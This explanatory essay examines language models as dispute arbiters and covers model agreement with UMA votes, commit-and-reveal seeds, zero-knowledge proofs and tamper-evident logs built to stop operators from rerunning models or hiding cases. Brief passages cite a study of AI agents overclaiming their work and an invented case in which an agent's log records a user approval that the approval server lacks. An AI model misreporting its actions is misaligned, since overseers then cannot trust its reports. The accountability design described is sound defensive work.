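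People disagreed about what "suit" means, so no undisclosed fact about the jacket would have settled the argument. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) criticises judges who ask a model for the ordinary meaning of a disputed word, because this assumes there is one correct answer. A judge would ordinarily compare the possible definitions and justify choosing one. A locked model would at least have picked its definition without information about who had bet on what. This makes the choice more impartial, but it doesn't make the definition correct. The same would be true of "workmanlike" in the builder's contract.

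### How five models ruled on disputed markets

In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tested whether models would reach the same results as the UMA vote. They collected Polymarket's records in October 2025 and found 558 disputed events, 259 of which had been finally resolved. They gave those 259 to five models with web search and told them to use only information from before the vote. They ran each model three times on each market and took its majority answer.

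| Model | Agreed with UMA's result | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

DeepSeek agreed with UMA on 232 markets and the search version of GPT-4o did so on 185, so the two models must have disagreed on at least 47. Under the same official rulebook, choosing one model over the other would have changed the result in nearly a fifth of the markets.

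The high scores measure agreement with the vote that critics accuse of bias, so they do not show that the models were right. A model that matched UMA every time would have reproduced any unfair rulings. The scores may also be inflated, because an instruction to ignore later information does not stop a search from returning it. Wen and colleagues do not report how many of the 259 markets ended in "No", so readers cannot tell how well a judge that always answered "No" would have done. Three matching runs are also modest evidence of determinacy, since a model that favoured one side in 80 percent of runs would still give three identical answers about 52 percent of the time.

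In a second experiment, Wen and colleagues asked four models to predict from the wording of a market's rules whether traders would dispute it. Half of the 1,098 test cases were disputed markets, so guessing would score 50 percent, and the models scored between 40 and 57 percent. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from events, such as conflicting reports and late confirmation, rather than from unclear drafting. The models may instead have been poor at spotting ambiguity. But the Strategy market fits the paper's explanation, since few traders would have asked when the sale had to become public until the company disclosed it a day late.

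### Models that change and parties who adapt

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. Hall would identify the model by a dated version name, but recording that name on a blockchain does not ensure that the provider will keep that version running or leave it unchanged. This may not matter for a bet that settles within weeks, but a building contract can last a year or more before anyone disputes the final payment.

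The builder and the client could instead choose a model whose weights anyone can download, put the hash of the weights in their contract, and each keep a copy. If they prefer a hosted model, the contract should specify what happens when it is no longer available, perhaps by naming a successor or a human arbitrator. Otherwise the operator will pick the replacement after the dispute has begun. Either way, the parties may be stuck with mistakes that a newer model would not make.

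People can also adapt to a rule once they know it. Tax authorities keep some of their warning signs secret because cheats who knew them would avoid them. Some adaptation is welcome, since a builder who learns that the arbiter looks for dated inspection reports may start having roofs inspected. It becomes gaming when the builder changes how the file looks without changing the roof. Kroll and colleagues observe that evidence is harder to game when it lies close to what the rule is trying to measure, or is expensive to alter. An independent surveyor's moisture reading is therefore harder to game than a confident cover letter. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* suggests putting the question to several models and comparing their answers, which would make learning one model's quirks less useful.

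As another defence, the operator can fix the prompt in advance and keep it secret from both sides. But secrecy may favour the builder, who can infer a good deal about the prompt from the results of past cases, while the client has none to study. Giving both sides the same test copy of the arbiter would be fairer, though the client might need help to use it.

### Predictable, neutral and right

Hall's claim that a judge need only be predictable is nearly correct for traders. Suppose an event has an 80 percent chance of happening, and the model is known to miss one in ten such events and never to report one that did not occur. A contract that pays a dollar if the model reports the event is worth 72 cents, and a trader who buys it at that price loses nothing on average. But the price no longer measures the chance of the event, and that measurement is much of what makes prediction markets useful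 to everyone else.

The client has no such price to adjust. A client who knew that the arbiter predictably excuses leaks could in theory have asked for a discount on the extension, but few would know to ask. Predictability also doesn't make a rule fair, since the most predictable rule would be that the builder always wins.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, described a more demanding standard in an essay for Nakamoto in January 2020. He calls a mechanism credibly neutral if people can easily see from its design that it does not discriminate for or against anyone. He gives four rules: leave specific people and outcomes out of the mechanism, let the public check its code and execution, keep it simple, and seldom change it.

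An arbiter like Hall's can satisfy most of these rules. Its prompt need not mention any builder, and the parties can fix the prompt for the life of their contract. The rule that is hard to satisfy is simplicity. Buterin warns that the designer of a mechanism with fifty interacting parameters can probably find settings that produce any desired result. A language model may have billions of parameters, and nobody can confirm that they are neutral by looking at them.

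One reply is that the origin of the weights matters more than their number. If another company trained a general-purpose model and released it before the contract existed, the model is unlikely to favour this particular builder. The operator's main way to favour the builder is then the prompt, which can be short enough for the client to read. This defence fails if the operator has trained the model further on cases it chose. It also doesn't rule out a general leaning towards builders, since Buterin notes that the designers of even a simple mechanism can favour a broad group. A general leaning would be enough for the operator, because builders as a group bring it repeat business. Buterin adds that a credibly neutral mechanism can still be terrible.

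### Whether publicity spoils expert judgement

Some philosophers doubt that openness helps trust as much as its advocates suppose. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, Onora O'Neill (2002) argued that people who know that everything they write will become public "may massage the truth". They produce bland reports and evasive statements, so the public gets more information but has less reason to believe it. People might similarly distrust an arbiter's published reasoning if the operator has tuned the model to write reasons that read well whether or not they explain its verdicts.

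C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that the damage goes further. Experts often act on reasons that outsiders cannot follow. If they must justify themselves to the public, they may stop acting on those reasons and do only what they can easily defend. His main example is Charity Navigator, which for years rated charities largely by how little they spent on overheads. The measure looked sensible to donors, but it pushed charities to cut staff they needed. An operator writing rules for homeowners to read might likewise replace "workmanlike" with a count of visible defects, which would lead builders to repair those defects and neglect the drainage.

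This is a serious objection to making an arbiter explain every judgement in simple terms, but a weaker one to fixing the rule in advance. Any skill a model has in judging roofs is stored in its weights, and nobody could put most of it into words. A hash fixes those weights exactly without requiring anyone to explain or simplify them. The parties can therefore hold the operator to one model and still have it apply a term as loose as "workmanlike".

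Nguyen also distinguishes transparency towards the public from transparency towards other experts, which he considers less harmful. An auditor who understands both building disputes and language models could examine the full prompt and the test results without the operator having to reduce them to a score. Nguyen still supports public scrutiny, and considers it most justified where the people under scrutiny are likely to be corrupt or biased and those watching them are careful and well-meaning. The public has good reason to suspect an operator that depends on one side for its income.

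O'Neill thinks people place trust well when they can trace a specific claim to its source and check it, and that a flood of information makes this harder. Billions of published weights would have that effect on the client. She does not defend secrecy, though, and a hash in the contract is the kind of claim she recommends, because the client, or a friend who knows computers, can compare it with the hash of the file the operator says it used.

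## Cryptographic commitments and fair random draws

A hash in the contract can fix a model that anyone can download, but sometimes people need to fix something they don't yet want to show. Suppose the human arbitrator who signs the award writes down a provisional figure before reading the software's draft, so that the parties can later see how much the draft influenced the award. The arbitrator should not be able to change the provisional figure after writing it down, and nobody else should be able to read it until it is revealed. A cryptographic commitment meets both requirements. Kroll and colleagues compare it to a document in a sealed envelope, except that anyone can copy and publish the envelope and nobody has to guard it.

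### How a commitment works

A commitment scheme is a public function that takes a message m and a random value r and returns a short string:

c = Commit(m; r).

The committer publishes c and keeps m and r secret. To open the commitment, the committer publishes m and r. Anyone can then apply the same function to them and compare the result with c.

The scheme is hiding if c reveals nothing useful about m. More precisely, an attacker picks any two messages and receives a commitment to one of them, chosen by a fair coin toss. With any practical amount of computing, the attacker's chance of guessing which message was chosen should be at most negligibly better than 1/2. The scheme is binding if nobody can in practice find two different messages, m and m′, and random values r and r′ such that Commit(m; r) = Commit(m′; r′). A committer who could do that could open the same commitment to either message.

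A good hash function H gives a simple scheme:

c = H(r ‖ m),

where ‖ means "followed by" and r is a string of 256 random bits. It is binding because two different openings would be two different files with the same hash.

The random value r matters when there are few possible messages. Suppose the award must be a whole number of dollars from 0 to 40,000. If the arbitrator published only H(m), the builder could hash all 40,001 amounts in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. With r included, the builder would have to try each amount with each of 2^256 random values, a number with 78 digits. The arbitrator also needs a new r for each commitment, because opening a commitment reveals its r.

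A commitment fixes its contents only once other people have it, so Kroll and colleagues suggest publishing it somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper. The committer can still cheat by committing to nonsense or refusing to reveal the contents. An overseer may then assume the worst, as courts sometimes do when a litigant destroys evidence. The committer can also publish commitments to two different rules and later reveal whichever is convenient, so the contract has to specify which commitment counts.

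### Flipping a coin by telephone

Commitments also let people who distrust each other make a random choice together. Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, imagined a newly divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to toss a coin for the car. If Alice tosses it and reports over the phone that Bob has lost, he has no reason to believe her.

In the simplest version of Blum's solution, Alice picks a large whole number and sends Bob a commitment to it. Bob guesses whether the number is even or odd, and Alice opens the commitment. If he guessed right, he gets the car. Bob cannot see the number before he guesses, and Alice cannot change it afterward. Either of them can make the toss fair by choosing at random. If Bob guesses at random, he wins half the time whatever Alice picked, and if Alice picks at random, no method of guessing helps him.

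The same procedure, called commit-and-reveal, works for larger groups and longer random numbers. Everyone commits to a random share, then everyone reveals their share, and a fixed formula combines them. One honest participant is enough to make the result random, as long as everyone is bound to their share before anyone reveals and nobody drops out.

Blum built the commitment from arithmetic. Bob multiplies two secret primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and tells Alice the product, n. For example, n could be 7 × 11 = 77, although Blum used products of 160 digits. Alice picks 9, squares it and sends Bob the remainder after division by 77, which is 4. Squaring 2, 68 or 75 would also have given 4. An easily computed quantity called the Jacobi symbol is +1 for 9 and 68 and −1 for 2 and 75, and Bob has to guess which symbol Alice's number has. No amount of computing helps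 him, because 4 fits both answers equally well. To cheat, Alice would need a number of each kind, such as 9 and 2. But their difference, 7, is one of Bob's primes, so if she could cheat, she could also factor n, which nobody can do in a reasonable time when n is large enough.

### When the last person to reveal walks away

Alice knows who has won as soon as Bob guesses, but Bob doesn't know until she opens the commitment. If she has lost, she can hang up and blame the connection. If they then toss again, and she can do this only once, her chance of winning the car rises from 50 to 75 percent. Blum's remedy was to have Alice and Bob sign their messages, so that a judge can force either of them to finish a toss whose result they dislike.

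Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that no exchange of messages can fully prevent a party from biasing a coin flip by quitting early. If two parties always agree on the result when both are honest, and their protocol takes r rounds, one of them can quit at a moment that moves the other's chance of getting a particular result at least 1/(8r + 2) away from one half. That is 10 percentage points for one round and about 0.12 points for a hundred. The theorem extends to larger groups in which at least half the members cheat together. If the operator, the builder and the client each supplied a share of a seed, the operator and the builder could collude as two-thirds of the group, so the client could not rely on the exchange of messages alone.

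One remedy is a deposit that participants lose if they fail to reveal. The deposit has to exceed what a participant could expect to gain by refusing. Suppose the builder sees that the seed will produce a loss, and that refusing to reveal would lead to a new draw with a 30 percent chance of $40,000. Refusing is then worth $12,000 on average, so the deposit would have to be larger than that, which many clients could not afford.

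Lee and Gee (2025), in *Commit-Reveal²*, combine deposits with a random order of revealing. Each participant seals a secret in two nested envelopes, and opening the outer envelopes produces a number that sets the order for opening the inner ones. With three participants, a lone cheat goes last only a third of the time, though one of two cheats working together still goes last two-thirds of the time. Lee and Gee estimate that a draw among three participants costs $4.46 in blockchain fees, and they leave a rigorous security proof to future work.

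A public randomness beacon, such as the one run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), publishes new random values on a schedule. If the participants agree to mix in a value that the beacon will publish after the last reveal, nobody can gain by quitting before they reveal, because nobody knows the result yet. But they have to trust the beacon. Kroll and colleagues report that some people distrust NIST's because the institute once standardised a random-number generator in which the National Security Agency very likely had a back door. People can also rig physical draws, for example by weighting the dice or chilling the winning ping-pong balls.

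A verifiable random function uses a secret key and a matching public one. For any input x, the key's owner can compute exactly one output y, along with a proof that y is correct. Nobody else can predict y, and the owner cannot choose it. Lee and Gee mention that two blockchain systems, Algorand and Ouroboros, use such functions. An operator could publish its public key before the builder and the client sign their contract, and later use the case file as x and y as the seed for the draw. However, the operator can privately compute y for as many inputs as it likes. If it could still add even a blank line to the file, it could try different versions until one gave a seed it liked, so the parties must close the file before the draw. The operator could also refuse to publish y.

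### Why the operator must not choose the seed

If a single run favours the builder with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent runs does so is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.3 and k = 10, this gives the earlier figure of 97 percent. On average the operator would need 3.3 runs to get a verdict for the builder. Even if p were 0.05, fifty runs would produce at least one such verdict 92 percent of the time.

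The client could not tell from reading the award that the operator had run the model more than once and kept the result it preferred. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, a legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had ruled for opposite sides of the same case. The expert found none of the analysis unsound. The model had just weighed the arguments differently, so the operator could publish respectable reasons with whichever result it kept.

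An operator who chooses the seed could gain more when a model's verdicts change more often between runs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models judge answers written by other models, ten times each, with the version fixed and the temperature at zero. On one standard set of comparisons, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13 percent of its verdicts, while rates for other judges were as high as 9.7 percent. On the items where the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed its verdict at all, the rate was about 40 percent. A newer model looked steadier in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), where Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether other models had reported their work honestly and gave the same verdict all eight times in 705 of 774 cases. Neither test used legal disputes. Eight matching verdicts also don't rule out a less common verdict that an operator could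 use, since a verdict with a 5 percent chance fails to appear in eight runs about two-thirds of the time. Choosing the seed gains an operator nothing when every seed gives the same verdict, but people are more likely to take close cases to an arbiter.

Asking the model to invent its own seed would not help. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found strong biases when models tried to draw random numbers, even with a tool for running code. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to reduce these biases but warns against using it where money is directly at stake, because someone with enough access to the system could predict the seeds. Kroll and colleagues cite a similar abuse of access by an employee of an American lottery association, who installed software on the machine that drew the numbers and used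 what it revealed to buy winning tickets.

### A seed that nobody controls

The operator, the builder and the client could produce the seed together as follows.

1. The contract records the hashes of the weights, the prompt and the sampling settings. It also names a beacon and gives the formula for the seed.
2. When submissions close, all three sign a single hash, h, which covers the weights, the prompt, the settings, the case number and the complete case file.
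3. Each of them draws a secret 256-bit share and publishes a commitment to it, with their own name and h sealed inside. Call the shares s₁, s₂ and s₃.
4. Once all three commitments are public, each of them opens their own by a deadline. The formula leaves out any share that arrives late.
5. After the deadline the beacon publishes its next value, b, and everyone computes the seed as H(h ‖ s₁ ‖ s₂ ‖ s₃ ‖ b).
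6. The operator runs the model with that seed and publishes the verdict.

The operator cannot choose the seed, because it commits to its own share before it sees the client's share or b. It can still run the model privately with other seeds, but it cannot present any of those verdicts as the official one, because everyone can compute the correct seed. If it rewrote the prompt or removed a photograph after learning the seed, the files would no longer match h, which the client signed.

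The builder might copy someone else's commitment and wait for them to reveal its contents, but the copy would contain that person's name instead of the builder's. Withholding a share gains nothing either, because the beacon value b is still unknown at the deadline. Without the beacon, the last person to reveal could choose between the seed with their share and the seed without it. If the builder revealed last, that choice alone would raise its chance of a favorable draw from 30 to 51 percent.

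An operator could also try to start the procedure several times and keep the best attempt. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, measured a similar attack on a system for spot-checking a model provider's work. The provider commits to the steps of its computation, and a random draw then decides which steps it must prove. When the draw depended only on the provider's own commitment, a dishonest provider could keep making new commitments until the draw missed the faked step. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2, a small early language model. Lim and Yong therefore want an outside service to accept exactly one commitment per request before the draw and to tie any retry to the original request. The attack would become possible again if the provider could choose among past beacon values. In the builder's case, the single signed h and a beacon value fixed by the deadline prevent both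 forms of the attack.

*VeriLLM* (2025) describes a shorter procedure that computes a public seed by hashing everyone's commitments once all are posted. The seed doesn't depend on a later reveal, so no one can affect it by refusing to reveal. But if the commitments are visible as they arrive, whoever posts last can try many and post the one that gives the seed they prefer.

If the operator sees a verdict for the client and reports a crash, the contract should make the operator rerun the case with the same seed. The operator might instead refuse to publish anything, which Lim and Yong leave to a separate rule. If the weights are public, the client can run the model and show what the verdict was. An operator and a builder who work together still cannot predict the client's share when they commit to theirs. If they also controlled the beacon, they could choose b after seeing every share. They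 seem very unlikely to corrupt a national standards institute over $40,000, and for larger sums the parties could combine several beacons.

The protocol requires that the same inputs and seed always give the same verdict. If identical runs can differ, the operator can rerun the case with the correct seed until it gets the verdict it wants.

Even with a fair seed, whether the client gets the money depends partly on chance. The Virginia Supreme Court removed a judge, James Shull, who had settled a hard child-custody question with a coin toss. The parties can reduce the role of chance by deriving eleven seeds from the agreed one, running the arbiter once with each, and taking the majority verdict. If the builder wins 30 percent of single runs, the majority vote lowers the builder's chance of winning to about 8 percent.

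### Proving that a secret rule decided the case

If the operator keeps its model secret, the client cannot rerun it. Kroll and colleagues address this with a method known as commit-and-prove. The operator publishes commitments A to the rule f, B to the case file x and C to the decision y. Without opening any of them, it then proves that it can open all three and that y = f(x). It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

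Blum's coin toss contains an early example of proving a fact about a secret. Bob could cheat by choosing primes of the wrong kind. All the numbers with the same square would then share one symbol, and since he knows the primes, he could work out which one. To reassure Alice, he sends her 80 squares. For each square, she asks at random for a root with symbol +1 or a root with symbol −1, and he has to supply it. If he had cheated, he would have a 1 in 2 chance of meeting each request and a 1 in 2^80 chance of meeting all 80. Alice is then convinced that n is suitable but still doesn't know the primes.

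Modern systems can prove the result of almost any computation. Some, such as *FlashProve-Next* (2026), can do this for large language models, including the random sampling of their output.

If the operator uses the same commitment A in every case, the public can confirm that one rule decided all of them. A court can later order the operator to open A and be sure that the rule it reveals is the one the operator used. The operator can also prove properties of the rule, for example that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. Kroll's later talk, *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, proposed using the method to show that a model was trained on particular data or ignores certain sensitive facts.

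Other researchers have designed similar systems for governments. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, judges, police and companies publish commitments to their surveillance actions and prove that these are consistent with one another. This gives the public some assurance without alerting suspects. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* describes a system that keeps the rules secret as well as the records, and prevents anyone from back-dating an entry.

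### The visa lottery that forgot to shuffle

Each year the US State Department holds a lottery that offers 50,000 visas to people from countries that send few immigrants. The law requires a strictly random order. Almost 15 million people applied for the 2012 lottery, and the department posted the winners on 1 May 2011. Applicants soon complained that nearly all the winners had entered on the first two days of the thirty-day application period.

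In *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012), the D.C. Circuit explained that a new program was supposed to shuffle the applications but took them in the order they were stored on the department's hard drives. As a result, 98 percent of the winners had applied on 5 or 6 October 2010. The rest were selected because the storage system had filled early gaps with later applications.

The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) found that managers had dropped a commercial program that had worked for years and asked a contractor to write a replacement. The contractor's tests checked the limits for each region and the total number of winners, but not whether the order was random.

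The State Department voided the results of its 2012 Diversity Visa lottery after about 22,000 winners had seen them. In its *Important Notice regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program* (2011), the department explained that the results were not a "fair, random selection". Some winners sued to keep their places, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the second draw, in which most of them lost.

Kroll and colleagues used this lottery to show how an agency that keeps secrets could make a random decision checkable. Publishing everything would compromise applicants' privacy, and nobody could reproduce a draw even with all the data, because the program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system. Their redesign has five steps.

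1. Long before the draw, the department publishes a commitment to its software in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal.
2. It publishes a commitment to all the data from the applications.
3. It creates a seed from a random value that it published before anyone applied, a value from independent organisations or a public ceremony, and a hash of each application.
4. It runs the draw and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software, given the committed data, produced the announced results.
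5. An oversight body checks that the software follows the law, and a court can order the department to open the commitments if someone challenges a result.

The department has to commit to the applications before the public ceremony. Otherwise it could learn the random numbers and then rearrange the applications to suit them. The proof also has to convince people who never applied, because some winners face reprisals at home from those who think the visa was a reward for secretly helping the United States.

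The cryptography alone would not have caught the 2011 error. The department would have committed to the faulty program, run it as committed and truthfully proved that it had done so. The fifth step could have helped, because an auditor who ran the program with two different seeds would have got the same winners both times and known that it was not shuffling.

Still, the redesign would have made the second draw less troubling. An agency that can void a lottery and hold another has much the same power as an operator that can rerun a model. When the D.C. Circuit upheld the second draw in 2012, it relied on sworn statements from the former head of the office that ran the software, and the plaintiffs argued that his account could not explain the results. With a recorded seed, the department could have corrected the program and rerun it on the original applications with the original random numbers.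 Officials would still have had some choice over how to correct the code, but they would not have had a new draw.

### Bad rules and missing cases

A biased arbiter could pass all of these checks, because a commitment to a bad rule is as secure as a commitment to a good one. Lim and Yong also point out that a commitment to a set of weights does not show that they belong to the advertised model.

Commitments also do not show that every case went through the committed rule. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in the visa lottery. The department could add applications from people who do not exist and, if one won, give the place to anyone it liked. Proving that the applications in the draw match the people who applied is harder than proving that the draw was correct, and Kroll and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from secure electronic voting.

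An arbiter's operator might leave cases out of what it publishes. Suppose it receives 500 disputes in a year and publishes valid proofs for 460, having settled the other 40 by hand for its best customers. Someone who examined all 460 proofs would find nothing wrong. To notice the missing 40, they would need a list of every dispute received that the operator could not shorten afterwards.

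## Records that cannot be quietly altered

A tamper-evident log is a record in which a check will reveal any later deletion or change, so the operator cannot shorten a list of disputes unnoticed. With an ordinary log file, whoever keeps it can delete a case and save the file again, and the new version will look as orderly as the old one.

Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* assumes that the organisation keeping a log cannot be trusted, so the organisation must prove to auditors that each entry is still there and that the log is consistent with its earlier versions. The commercial products of the time were write-only storage devices, and Crosby and Wallach objected that the security of these products depended on the device working correctly. The operator of a tamper-evident log can still change or destroy it, but not without leaving evidence.

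### From a hash chain to a tree

The simplest design is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what AI agents may do, the hash of entry i is in essence

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the content of the entry. If the operator edits case 312, its hash changes and no longer matches the value used in entry 313. Correcting 313 breaks 314, and so on to the end. The last hash, called the head, therefore fixes the whole history.

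But the head protects the chain only if someone other than the operator has a copy. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that a person with full access could recompute the entire chain, and only an outside copy of the head would expose this. Deleting the latest entries is even easier. The checking function in *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, accepts a chain with its latest entries missing, and even an empty one.

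A chain is also slow to check. To confirm that the head still covers the first of a million cases, the client would have to recompute every later link, which takes about 32 megabytes of data even if each entry holds only a 32-byte hash.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, removes most of that work. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates it with four records. The log keeper hashes each record, giving h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, and then hashes these in pairs:

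h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄).

Hashing the two results together gives the tree head, H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄).

Suppose the client's case is record 3. The proof that this record is in the log, called an inclusion proof, consists of h₄ and h₁₂. The client computes h₃ from their own copy of the record, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and compares the result with the published head. To fake a match, the operator would need two different inputs with the same hash.

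Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A tree with 20 levels of pairing holds 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, cases, so the proof for a log of a million cases needs about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Crosby and Wallach's version recorded more than 1,750 events a second and answered more than 8,000 audits a second, far more than an arbitration service needs.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose the client saved the head when the log held four records, and the log now holds eight. The operator supplies one hash, covering records 5 to 8. The client hashes the saved head together with this hash and should get the new head. If the operator had altered or removed any of the first four records, the result wouldn't match the new head. The proof needs a few more hashes when the old log ends partway through a branch, but about 20 are enough for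 a log of a million cases.

### Showing different logs to different people

An operator could keep two logs, showing the client one that includes case 312 and the auditor one that omits it to make the published results look better. Each log is consistent with its own past, so the client and the auditor both receive valid proofs. They would discover the deception only by comparing log heads.

Independent witnesses can check each new head for the client and the auditor. Each witness stores the last head it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. The client and the auditor then reject any head without enough witness signatures. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) traces the idea to CoSi, a 2016 protocol in which a diverse group of witnesses must validate a statement before anyone accepts it.

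If a head needs signatures from k of n witnesses, any two accepted heads share at least 2k − n signers. Suppose a builders' association, a consumer group and three universities act as witnesses, and a head needs four of their five signatures. The operator would need at least three dishonest witnesses to get two conflicting heads accepted. If a head needed only three signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough. But a higher threshold also makes the log more likely to stop. With four signatures required, it stops whenever two witnesses are offline.

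The recorder for AI systems in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) lacks this protection. It links each period's records to the previous period's, but it has no witnesses and no way for users to compare heads.

### Certificate Transparency

The best-known working example protects websites. A browser accepts a site as genuine because a company called a certificate authority has issued a certificate confirming who controls the site. If an authority makes a mistake or is hacked, it can issue a certificate to an impostor without the site's owner knowing.

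Certificate Transparency publishes these certificates in logs built on Merkle trees. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling say its purpose is to let anyone audit the authorities and the logs themselves. They intend for browsers to eventually refuse unlogged certificates, which would force authorities to log them. Major browsers, including Chrome and Safari, now do this. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the same kind of log to AI agents, puts the number of protected certificates in the billions.

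In September 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. A subsidiary of the security company Symantec had issued it during internal testing. Symantec's first audit found 23 improper test certificates. Google quickly found more in the logs, and a second audit raised the count by more than 2,600. Without a public log, outsiders would have had little basis for challenging Symantec's first figure. Chrome later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

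Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority, Fina, issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that Cloudflare uses for a public service. The certificates appeared in public logs, but nobody reported them until September 2025, even though Cloudflare itself runs a service that alerts website owners to new certificates. An arbiter's log would have the same weakness if clients looked up only their own cases and nobody was responsible for examining the rest.

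Logs can also fail by accident. In 2021 a single flipped bit corrupted a certificate log run by DigiCert. DigiCert had already signed a head that covered the bad value, so it could not correct the entry without contradicting that head, and the log had to stop accepting certificates. An arbiter's operator should therefore submit its entries to more than one log.

The browsers' refusal is the part most worth copying. The builder's contract could make an award binding only if it comes with an inclusion proof. The operator would then have to log every award it wanted the parties to obey, though it could still leave out whatever came before the award.

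### What an arbiter should record

A log is useful only if people can use it to settle their questions about the arbiter. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. An operator's claim that "we run each case once" fails this test. A better claim would be "For every case filed in March, we ran the model named in the contract once, using the seed from the agreed formula, as the filing and run records show."

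Under Zhao's rule, one genuine exception contradicts a claim that every case complied, even if other records are missing. Supporting the claim requires showing that the records captured every case and that every case complied. If a necessary record has been lost, the claim is undecidable.

For the builder's dispute, the log would need at least these entries:

| Entry | When the operator logs it | What it helps to check |
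|---|---|---|
| Commitments to the weights, prompt and settings | Before the contract begins, and at any change | Whether the operator switched the rule |
| Each submission as it arrived, and the text the model received | On arrival and before the run | Whether the software cut or altered one side's evidence |
| A copy of every source the model retrieved | During the run | Whether the model relied on something neither side saw |
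| The seed and the values that produced it | Before the run | Whether the operator chose a convenient seed |
| Every run, including crashes and discarded results | At the start and end of each run | Whether the operator kept trying until it liked the verdict |
| The draft award | Before the human arbitrator opens it | What the software recommended |
| The human's edits, with times | As the human makes them | How much the human changed |
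| The final award | On the day of issue | Whether everyone received the same text |

The operator logs the start of a run before it can see the result, so that an abandoned run leaves an unfinished entry that someone can ask about. The record also needs full copies of retrieved sources, because a web page may change before the client reads it.

It also matters who writes each entry. Zhao gives an invented example of a firm that says a person approves every email its AI agent sends to outsiders with documents. For one such email, the agent's own log says the user clicked to confirm in a chat window, but the separate server that issues approvals has no record of approving it. If the server's log is complete, that email contradicts the firm's claim. Similarly, a note in the operator's log that "the arbitrator approved the award" is weak evidence. It would be stronger if the human arbitrator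 signed a hash of the final text with a key that the operator does not hold. Even then, as Zhao says of the email, the records cannot establish what the approver understood.

### Cases that never reach the log

Kroll argued that cryptographic audit logs make departures from the right values "apparent and undeniable". This is true of events in the log, but hashes cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The recorder protects the events it receives but does not guarantee that it receives them all. *Mandato* (2026), a similar design, claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator. Its hashes can support this claim only for actions that passed through its software, because an action that bypassed the software would leave the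 hashes unchanged.

Numbering filings in order makes a missing one obvious, because the log jumps from, say, 311 to 313. But *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) notes that, in an existing standard for system messages, sequence numbers can expose a gap without establishing which steps should have produced a message. The contract therefore has to define which records are required, for example by requiring every number to lead to an award, a settlement or a withdrawal. Someone also has to go through the whole log to find missing numbers. Google expects a small number of dedicated auditors to do this, while the client can check an inclusion proof on a phone.

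A signed receipt prevents the operator from giving the client's case number to another case. When the client files, the operator returns a signed message containing the case number, a hash of the submission, the time, and a deadline for entering the case in the log. Certificate Transparency uses similar promises. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft from the IETF, which writes internet standards, explains that anyone who has seen such a promise can later demand an inclusion proof, and that a log's failure to supply it is evidence against the log. If the operator refuses to issue a receipt, the client knows at once, before the operator has any verdict to hide.

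Not every client needs to check. Suppose the operator hides 40 of its 500 cases, and each affected client independently has a 5 percent chance of asking for a proof. The chance that at least one asks is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 percent. If the operator can guess which clients will never check, it can hide their cases with less risk of being caught.

Receipts cover only events that a party can see, and the client doesn't see discarded runs. An outside company may have a record of those runs. Figuera proposes that each online service an AI agent uses sign a receipt for what it observed, encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a witnessed log. If the operator rents its model from a provider, the provider could issue a receipt for every run, and the operator would have to explain why case 312 had ten.

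Figuera acknowledges that an agent that never calls the service produces no receipt, that a service may collude with the operator, and that services currently have no reason to take part. An operator could also download a model with public weights and rerun the case on its own machines, where no provider would see it. The jointly chosen seed is the better defence against such private reruns.

An operator could also improve its record by inventing cases, such as a hundred disputes that clients won. Zhao notes that auditing standards distinguish whether recorded events happened from whether the records include every event. Requiring both parties to sign each filing would make cases harder to invent, since the operator would need people willing to pose as the builder and the client, or false identities for them.

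### Publishing hashes instead of case files

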